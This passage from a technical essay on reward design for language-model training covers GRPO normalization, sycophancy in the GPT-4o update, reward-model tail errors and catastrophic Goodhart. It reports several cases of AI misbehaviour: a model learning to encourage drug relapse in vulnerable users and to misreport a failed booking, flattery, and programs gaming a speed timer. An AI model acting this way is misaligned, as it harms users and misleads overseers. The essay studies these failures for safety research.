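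$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, $G$ is the number of runs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight runs score 1 and the other scores −10. The mean is −0.375, so the bad run is 9.625 below it. The standard deviation is 3.638, which gives the bad run an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If the bad run scores −1,000,000 instead, its distance from the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same.

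*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no run's advantage can be further from zero than $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which changes the figure to 2.47 (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026), but the size of the reward still has no effect. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) shows that one excellent run among equals also has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, however good it is.

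The division can also make tiny differences large. *ViRA* (2026) describes a group of twelve runs that all reach the right answer, but one is penalized slightly for zooming into an image once more than the others. That run gets −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the runs are right gets only −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, so a numerical reward turns back into a pairwise comparison.

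Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse what an agent learns. Suppose the agent that can skip a backup gets the utilities of policies A and B as its rewards: 1 for a run with a backup, and 2 for a run without one, or −1,000 in the 1% of cases where the update fails. Each group has four runs of each kind. If none of the runs without a backup fails, GRPO gives them +1 and gives the others −1. About 4% of groups include a failure, and the failed run usually gets −2.65. Averaged over all groups, runs without a backup score 1.9 higher than runs with one, so training encourages skipping it. Without the division, they score 9.02 lower, which is the true difference in expected value. The 1.9 difference would stay the same if the reward for a failure were −1,000,000 instead of −1,000.

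Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtract the mean but don't divide. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO for a different reason, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. RLOO subtracts the average of the other runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods differ only by a constant factor.

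| Reward of the eighth run, if the other seven score 1 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −2.65 | −0.00875 | −0.01 |
| −10 | −2.65 | −9.625 | −11 |
| −1,000,000 | −2.65 | −875,001 | −1,000,001 |

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested the division directly by training models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the true probability is 90%, predicting 99% instead of 90% raises the reward by 0.095 nine times in ten and lowers it by 2.3 one time in ten, so the 99% prediction wins most comparisons but earns a lower reward on average.

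In a simulation, GRPO learned to give the most extreme forecasts available, 1% or 99%. Its forecasts were wrong by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when it did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with an average error of 29 points with the division and 4 points without it. In both tests, the division barely changed accuracy at picking the likelier outcome, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Rewards vary more between runs when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence the most.

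Because Bereket and Leskovec changed only this step, their experiment is good evidence that the division causes overconfidence, but it doesn't show that pairwise labels cause it. The largest penalty was only 4.6, so it is still unclear how training would respond to a reward of −1,000,000.

There are reasons to keep the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it adapts the size of each training step to the prompt. Without it, a single update based on an advantage of −875,001 could ruin a model. Li and colleagues regard extreme rewards as likely errors and propose limiting their influence even more tightly. This makes sense if a faulty grader produced the −1,000,000, but not if the agent really erased the database. Liu, Dong and colleagues report in *GDPO* (2026) that DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division, but removing it did not improve results overall in their own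 tests on calling software tools.

Dividing by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of prompts preserves the rewards' relative sizes within the batch, but one enormous penalty would shrink every other advantage in it. Developers can also treat safety separately, as *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) does with a rule that gives any run with a safety violation a lower advantage than every clean run in its group. This stops high rewards elsewhere from making up for a violation, but the rule has no effect until a violation occurs in training.

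### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

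The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Such tests covered ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

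OpenAI's account suggests that ratings contributed to the problem, but it can't separate their effect from those of the other changes. A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, so the case doesn't show that pairwise comparisons caused the harm, though they were among the measures that failed to reveal it.

The sycophancy itself wasn't rare, since it affected the model's general manner. Serious harm to a few users would be the rare event, and OpenAI's account doesn't measure it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

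### Harm to a small group of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that feedback can cause harm, although its users were simulated. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from conversations. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a vulnerable minority gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

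Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans but behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour, and even in a test with a realistic mix of users, only 2% of cases would have involved vulnerable ones.

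The model behaved well before training, so this experiment shows that optimising for feedback caused the harm. But the feedback consisted of ratings of single conversations, not comparisons, and the experiment had no real users. The problem also differs from that of the students who need the Pell Grant, who prefer the answer that helps them but are outvoted by the majority. Here, the vulnerable users' ratings favour the answer that harms them, and the model can respond to them differently from other users. Asking them how strongly they liked the encouragement would not correct this bias towards the harmful answer, and might strengthen it.

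Williams and colleagues also tried adding examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF during training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, this filter stopped the model from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

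## How well reward models judge the best and worst answers

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it ranks two answers the same way people do. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best models match human labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% of the time on its harder successor.

Such an average is a poor measure of how well a reward model judges extreme answers, because few test pairs contain one. If 1 answer in 1,000 is terrible, only about 0.2% of random pairs include a terrible answer. A reward model could misrank every one of those pairs and still rank about 99.8% of all pairs correctly.

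Optimisation, by contrast, favours the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-n, the simplest form, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time and almost never from the bottom half. A scoring error that hardly affects the average can therefore change which answer users see.

### Why errors at the top cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much each kind of error costs in RLHF. They start from the exact solution, in which an answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. They also assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The reward model uses the same scale but may put answers in the wrong places. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers it scores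 at $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

A perfect reward model has $q(u) = u$. Where $q(u)$ differs from $u$, the formula multiplies the error by $e^{u/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error at the top of the scale counts about 22,000 times as much as an equal error at the bottom, because the trained policy takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth of scores and fewer than 1 in 12,000 from the bottom tenth. The KL divergence from the starting model does not depend on the reward model's mistakes, so any loss of quality comes from the mistakes alone.

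Zhang and colleagues then compare artificial reward models that get one part of the scale exactly backwards and the rest right. If the backwards part is half the scale, the formula gives these averages:

| β | No errors | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The starting model averages 0.50. With the top half reversed, training helps at first, but most of the gain disappears as the penalty weakens. With the bottom half reversed, training works almost as well as with no errors. Zhang and colleagues found that even a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible win rate once the policy has moved a moderate distance. They conclude that ranking high-quality answers accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

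### When ranking the good answers is not enough

That conclusion depends on how quality is measured. An answer's quality is its percentile among the starting model's answers, so average quality equals the win rate against the starting model. The worst answer scores 0 whether it is clumsily worded or could kill someone.

Suppose instead that the worst 1 in 1,000 answers has a utility of −1,000,000 and every other answer has a utility equal to its percentile. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reward model that makes no errors, about 1 in 2.2 million of the trained policy's answers is terrible, and its expected value is about 0.44. If the reward model reverses the ranking of the bottom half, it places terrible answers in the middle of the scale. About 1 in 15,000 of the policy's answers is then terrible, and its expected value falls to about −66. The win rate falls only from 0.900 to 0.898.

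Stronger optimisation would solve this particular problem. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the policy gives only answers that score near the top, so terrible answers that score in the middle of the scale practically disappear.

The problem is worse if the reward model scores a terrible answer as excellent. Suppose it puts the worst 1 in 1,000 answers at the very top and ranks everything else correctly. It still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but the trained policy gives a terrible answer 1% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises that to 9.5%. The win rate also rises, from about 0.89 to 0.90, so a developer who watched only the win rate would see a slight improvement.

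The mathematics in *Chasing the Tail* covers this case because the weight depends on the score an answer receives, not the score it deserves. However, the paper's practical advice, to get better at separating excellent answers from great ones, does not address it, because a reward model can learn to do that from examples that contain no dangerous answers.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can raise or lower the probability of each answer separately. The agent that can skip a backup cannot adjust the probability of each finished run this way, so even a perfect ranking of those runs would not show whether it should skip the backup.

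The argument for accuracy at the top is even stronger for rare excellent answers than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Suppose the best 1 in 1,000 answers is worth 1,000, and $\beta$ is 0.01. A perfect reward model leads to an expected value of about 96. One that identifies the top tenth but can't rank the answers within it leads to about 11, although the win rate falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. Objectives that target the maximum also depend on identifying such answers.

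### Rubrics that separate great answers from excellent ones

Training a reward model on excellent answers is difficult because the starting model rarely produces any. A stronger model can supply them, but the reward model may then learn the stronger model's superficial habits instead of what makes its answers good. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from stronger models to the training data of a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward model guided the policy no better than before.

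The researchers used rubrics instead. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, with weights from 1 to 3. A smaller model checked each answer against the list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and turned what distinguished them into a new or revised criterion. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them met. The full method repeatedly scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and refines the rubric by comparing the top two.

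The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics of each kind. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, in the last row, a varied group of strong models. The win rates are against a finished version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger and weaker answers.

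| Pairs used to sharpen the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
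| Four great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Great pairs helped more than good ones in every field. In longer runs on health and finance, the policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the best rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by experts, rose from 0.300 to 0.351, so the gain wasn't limited to GPT-4.1's ratings.

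However, accuracy at the top can't fully explain the win rates. The varied pairs gave the highest win rates but slightly lower agreement on stronger answers than four great pairs from a single model. Even the best rubric agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the stronger pairs, although this figure counts every tie as a mistake. The stronger answers were also ordinary outputs of a better model, so they were still far from the best answer in 1,000.

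The method also does little about disastrous answers. The reward is a share of criteria met, so it can't fall below 0, and the largest weight is only three times the smallest. If the criteria on a medical rubric have a total weight of 20, an answer that fails one criterion by recommending the wrong dose loses at most 15% of the maximum reward. In health, comparisons of good answers were somewhat more likely than comparisons of great ones to add penalties and prohibitions to the rubric, because the weaker answers contained more obvious mistakes. Only 1.8% of all rubric changes concerned risk analysis or safety.

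### Wrong answers with a wider spread of scores

Researchers can use best-of-n to study the effect of harder selection without retraining anything. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

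Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The mean matters most when $n$ is small, and the spread matters most when $n$ is large. If right answers (subscript $c$) have the higher mean but wrong answers (subscript $w$) have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up after about $n^\star$ draws, where

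$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose a reward model's scores average 2 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest score among them matches the highest among the right answers after about 3,000 draws of each. If their standard deviation is 2, this takes about 7 draws. The model's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer differs much less between the two cases, at 87% and 81%.

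This risky pattern was common. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and both the higher average and the narrower spread in 71%. With one small reward model, increasing the number of draws from 32 to 8,192 raised overall accuracy from 32.6% to 37.3%. But in the cases that Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%, a drop that a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

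Those cases are by definition the ones where accuracy eventually fell, so they don't show what usually happens. A wide spread is only a warning sign, since it can come from answers with very low scores, which are never chosen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones under all six reward models. The bell-curve formula doesn't account for this difference.

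Yano and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping early. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers, and stops drawing once the formula predicts that wrong answers have caught up with right ones. In the reward-hacking cases, the small model's accuracy was 7.9% with the rule, compared with 3.7% at the largest number of draws. The rule reduced computation by about 28% and barely changed overall accuracy.

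### Testing the top of the scale directly

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a more direct check, called tail calibration. A developer sorts answers by score and measures how good they really are at each percentile. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the average result of best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. Gui and colleagues prove that more draws can make the result worse only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. Checking for a decrease depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so stretching their scale doesn't affect the check.

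How well a reward model picks out the best answers depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality, which is limited to some range, plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very high scores still indicate very good answers, and best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, keeps improving as n grows. If the errors have exponential tails, the improvement levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error, so the chosen answer ends up no better than a random one. (A KL penalty can fail to prevent a similar collapse in training.) Best-of-n can do even worse than random if the errors are larger for bad answers, a pattern Yano and colleagues found in most of their cases. In one simulation with such errors, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but sampling more answers still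 lowered the quality of the chosen one.

A fault confined to a reward model's highest scores is also hard to find. If it affects only the top 1 in 10,000 answers, it can change at most 0.32% of selections when choosing from 32 answers, but up to 63% when choosing from 10,000. A test on a limited number of answers therefore can't show that a larger search is safe. The loss in expected utility can be as large as the share of selections affected multiplied by the range of possible utilities. With a range of one million, even 0.32% could mean a loss of more than 3,000.

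The results on real reward models are more reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. Some of those failures were large. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points.

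Ordinary pairwise accuracy was almost as good as tail calibration at predicting where limiting the number of draws would help. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, pairwise accuracy scored 0.972 and tail calibration 0.983, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairwise accuracy is therefore useful for predicting common failures among the highest-scoring answers. This experiment can't show whether it also predicts rare ones, because with 32 answers per prompt, even the highest-scoring answer represents the top 3%.

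### Different scores for equally good answers

A reward model can also give very different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers because there were winners in singles and doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It scored Farah lower than Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

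Reward models often give clearly different scores to equally good answers, which Viswanathan and colleagues call oversensitivity. On a part of RewardBench 2 in which many answers are equally good, Skywork V1 scored the better answer clearly higher in 99% of pairs where one was better. But when two answers were equally good, it gave them nearly equal scores only 42% of the time. Three other well-known reward models did so 35% to 45% of the time. Most accuracy tests miss this problem because they contain only pairs with a clear winner.

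These false differences can matter more as training succeeds. Once a policy has stopped giving bad answers, most of the remaining variation in score may come from irrelevant features. In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on comparisons, of which 80% favoured following instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first got better at the task, then filled its answers with hedging words and got worse at the task.

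Their remedy is to group answers whose scores are probably equivalent. They estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal signals switched off. Answers whose scores differ little relative to this uncertainty go into the same group, and each group gets a whole number as its reward. For Skywork V1, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs that received nearly equal scores from 42% to 53%, but lowered the share of better answers that received clearly higher scores from 99% to 97%. In 24 training comparisons, grouped rewards gave clearly better results in 10 and clearly worse results in none.

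This can be consistent with *Chasing the Tail*, which calls for finer distinctions among good answers. That paper concerns real differences that reward models fail to capture, while grouping addresses false differences that they add. But grouping removes even more information about how much better one answer is than another. If a good answer, a mediocre one and a fatal one fall into three separate groups, their rewards are 3, 2 and 1, so the gap between mediocre and fatal is the same as the gap between good and mediocre. A breakthrough may also end up in the same group as a competent answer if its reward score is uncertain.

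### Whether judges can recognise excellent work

All these methods rely on someone being able to recognise an excellent answer. That is uncertain for work such as research, where nobody can check the value of an idea straight away. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5.

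At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Each then discussed the proposals with a colleague and revised the scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgement after the discussion, researchers outside the conversation agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%.

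These figures imply small gaps in score. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with the same probability. Agreement of 53% then implies a probability of about 62%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.5. Agreement of 77% implies a probability of about 87% and a gap of 1.9. Training on these judgements would do little to make a reward model score an exceptional proposal far above an ordinary one.

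The AI judges did worse. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they were instructed not to. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

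A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, so better conditions might help.

Even perfect agreement would not show whether the judges can recognise exceptional research. A score of 5 means that a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, so the scale can't distinguish a breakthrough from good professional work. The two-point rule also selects pairs that differ clearly in quality, and choosing between a very good idea and an extraordinary one is probably harder. Finally, the labels record researchers' opinions of the proposals, not the results of carrying them out.

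## The danger of optimising a reward with extreme values

If a reward could reflect the full size of the stakes, scoring mistakes could be just as large. A reward model that can give a breakthrough 1,000,000 points can also give a worthless answer the same score by mistake. Scores that level off, as they do in Bradley–Terry fitting, limit how much one such mistake can distort training.

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to contain reward errors, and Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used one in 2026. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this protection can fail completely. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no more useful than that model.

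### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Suppose the chance that one of the starting model's answers scores above $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The average score is 2, and one answer in a trillion scores above a million. Now suppose training raises the frequency of those answers to one in 100,000 and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Each of them scores above a million, so the average rises by at least about 10, and by about 20 if they keep their frequencies relative to one another.

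With $q = 10^{-12}$ as the old frequency and $p = 10^{-5}$ as the new one, the KL divergence is

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \approx 0.00016 - 0.00001 = 0.00015$$

in nats, the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. If $\beta$ is 1, the policy gains at least 10 points of reward and pays a penalty of 0.00015. Choosing even rarer answers makes the bargain better.

| Answers that training makes more common | New frequency | Rise in average reward | KL cost in nats |
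|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above a million | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |
| Scores above a billion | 1 in 100 million | about 20 | 0.0000002 |
| Scores above 10¹⁵ | 1 in a billion | about 2 million | 0.00000005 |

The general proof works the same way. Raising the probability of a score above $t$ from $q$ to $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/q)$. In a heavy-tailed distribution, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

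The first policy in the table behaves like the starting model in all but 1 in 100,000 cases. If an answer's true value always lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average true value is within 0.00001 of the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model has almost the same average true value, if true value is light-tailed.

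Without that condition, the outcome can be much worse. If each of those extreme answers is really a disaster with a utility of −1,000,000, the same policy lowers average utility by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the proof, notes that true value could fall without limit.

The theorem applies to language models because each new token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not cover agents whose actions have unpredictable results. A real model has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum, but the danger still arises if the rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

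The theorem also doesn't show that training will find these policies. With a fixed $\beta$, a policy may do even better by moving much further from the starting model, and its usefulness then depends on how training goes. Kwa and colleagues think a useless policy is likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting $\beta$ to hold it at a target. Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a mistaken score of a million once in a trillion times. With the KL divergence capped at 7.7 nats, the trained policy can give that answer 30% of the time, for an average reward of 300,000, which is more than ordinary improvements in quality could achieve.

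### Light tails and independent errors

If scores follow a bell curve, a small KL divergence can't raise the average score by much. With a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the average by at most 0.017, and raising it by 10 takes 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. For example, if both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises average true value and average error by 10 each, so half the gain in reward comes from true value.

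Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. A reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. In one of their examples, the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but has large bell-curve errors for middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of true value, nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are middling ones with large positive errors.

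Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption. If true value and error follow bell curves with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true value of answers that score above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

If true value varies more than the error does, this fraction is always positive, so selecting higher scores keeps improving the answers. But if the error has a variance of 4, true value has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. Each extra point of score then lowers true value by a quarter of a point, so light tails alone don't guarantee that selecting higher scores improves the answers.

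Their heavy-tailed example has a worse outcome than the one in *Catastrophic Goodhart* because large errors occur mainly on bad answers. True value averages 1 and can't fall below 0. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the chance is $1/x^3$, their average true value is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives a worse result here because its extreme errors are more closely tied to worthless answers.

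*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. A policy that is only as good as the starting model after optimisation is a weak case, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example is a strong one.

### What reward models look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed bell curves. Starling's scores for the random strings were harder to classify because of an outlier, but were consistent with light tails.

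Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly changing tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, which is very little for a policy that diverges from the Llama model by 13.35 nats.

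These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. But a sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about answers that occur once in a trillion, and the search covered only a small part of the possible strings. The tests also measured total scores, not errors.

Heavy tails are more likely when the reward comes from the outside world. The forum post gives wealth, financial returns and faults in physics simulators as examples. Agents have exploited such faults to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. The post also describes how an agent might persuade a person or another model to write down an enormous number if ratings have no upper limit.

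A reward model can also cause harm without giving any enormous scores. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a hypothetical harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model can wrongly rate them highly while its average error stays low. A policy may then learn to give them, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is a worst-case analysis, and actual training may do better.

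### Whether anyone would notice

A commenter on the forum post raised the good objection that a policy has to produce some answers with extreme rewards during training to learn from them, and developers could easily spot such outliers. The criticism was accepted, and the description of detecting the problem was changed from "impossible" to "difficult".

The worked example supports the commenter. If an answer appears once in a trillion samples, a training run with a million samples has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. If it does appear, its reward of a million will stand out in the records. The authors replied that they were mainly worried about future methods that optimise better or are harder to inspect, such as an agent that learns from situations it only imagines.

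Developers have caught some false rewards and missed others. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster programs for graphics chips, with the measured speedup as its reward. In an early version, 82 of 250 programs ran part of their work where the timer did not record it, which produced a false 18-fold speedup overall. The researchers corrected the timer and added a second model to inspect programs after any sudden jump in reward. But outside users discovered another trick, in which a program postponed its calculations until the timer had stopped.

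Monitoring therefore helps most when a false reward is far outside the normal range. It also requires someone to check whether an outlier is false, because a rare excellent result would also fall outside that range.

### Penalties that respond to rare, large changes

KL misses the danger because it averages the logarithm of each change in probability. In the worked example, some answers become ten million times more common, but the logarithm of ten million is only 16, and the policy gives those answers once in 100,000 times. Rényi divergence puts more weight on such changes:

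$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the policy in the worked example has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. Raising the threshold from a million to a billion, with the same gain in reward, leaves the Rényi divergence at 4.6 nats.

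Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the rise in average reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. They describe the tail with a number $\theta$, where the chance of a reward above $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$. A bell curve has $\theta = 2$, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. The bound on the gain in reward grows with the divergence raised to the power $1/\theta$, so it is weaker for heavier tails. The bound doesn't cover the worked example, because $1/x^2$ falls more slowly than $e^{-t^\theta}$ for every positive $\theta$.

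The theorem limits only the reward a policy can collect and does not guarantee that its answers improve. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers of up to 10, and used a stronger reward model to judge quality. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The same difference appeared when a policy learned to attack a reward model with strange strings of tokens.

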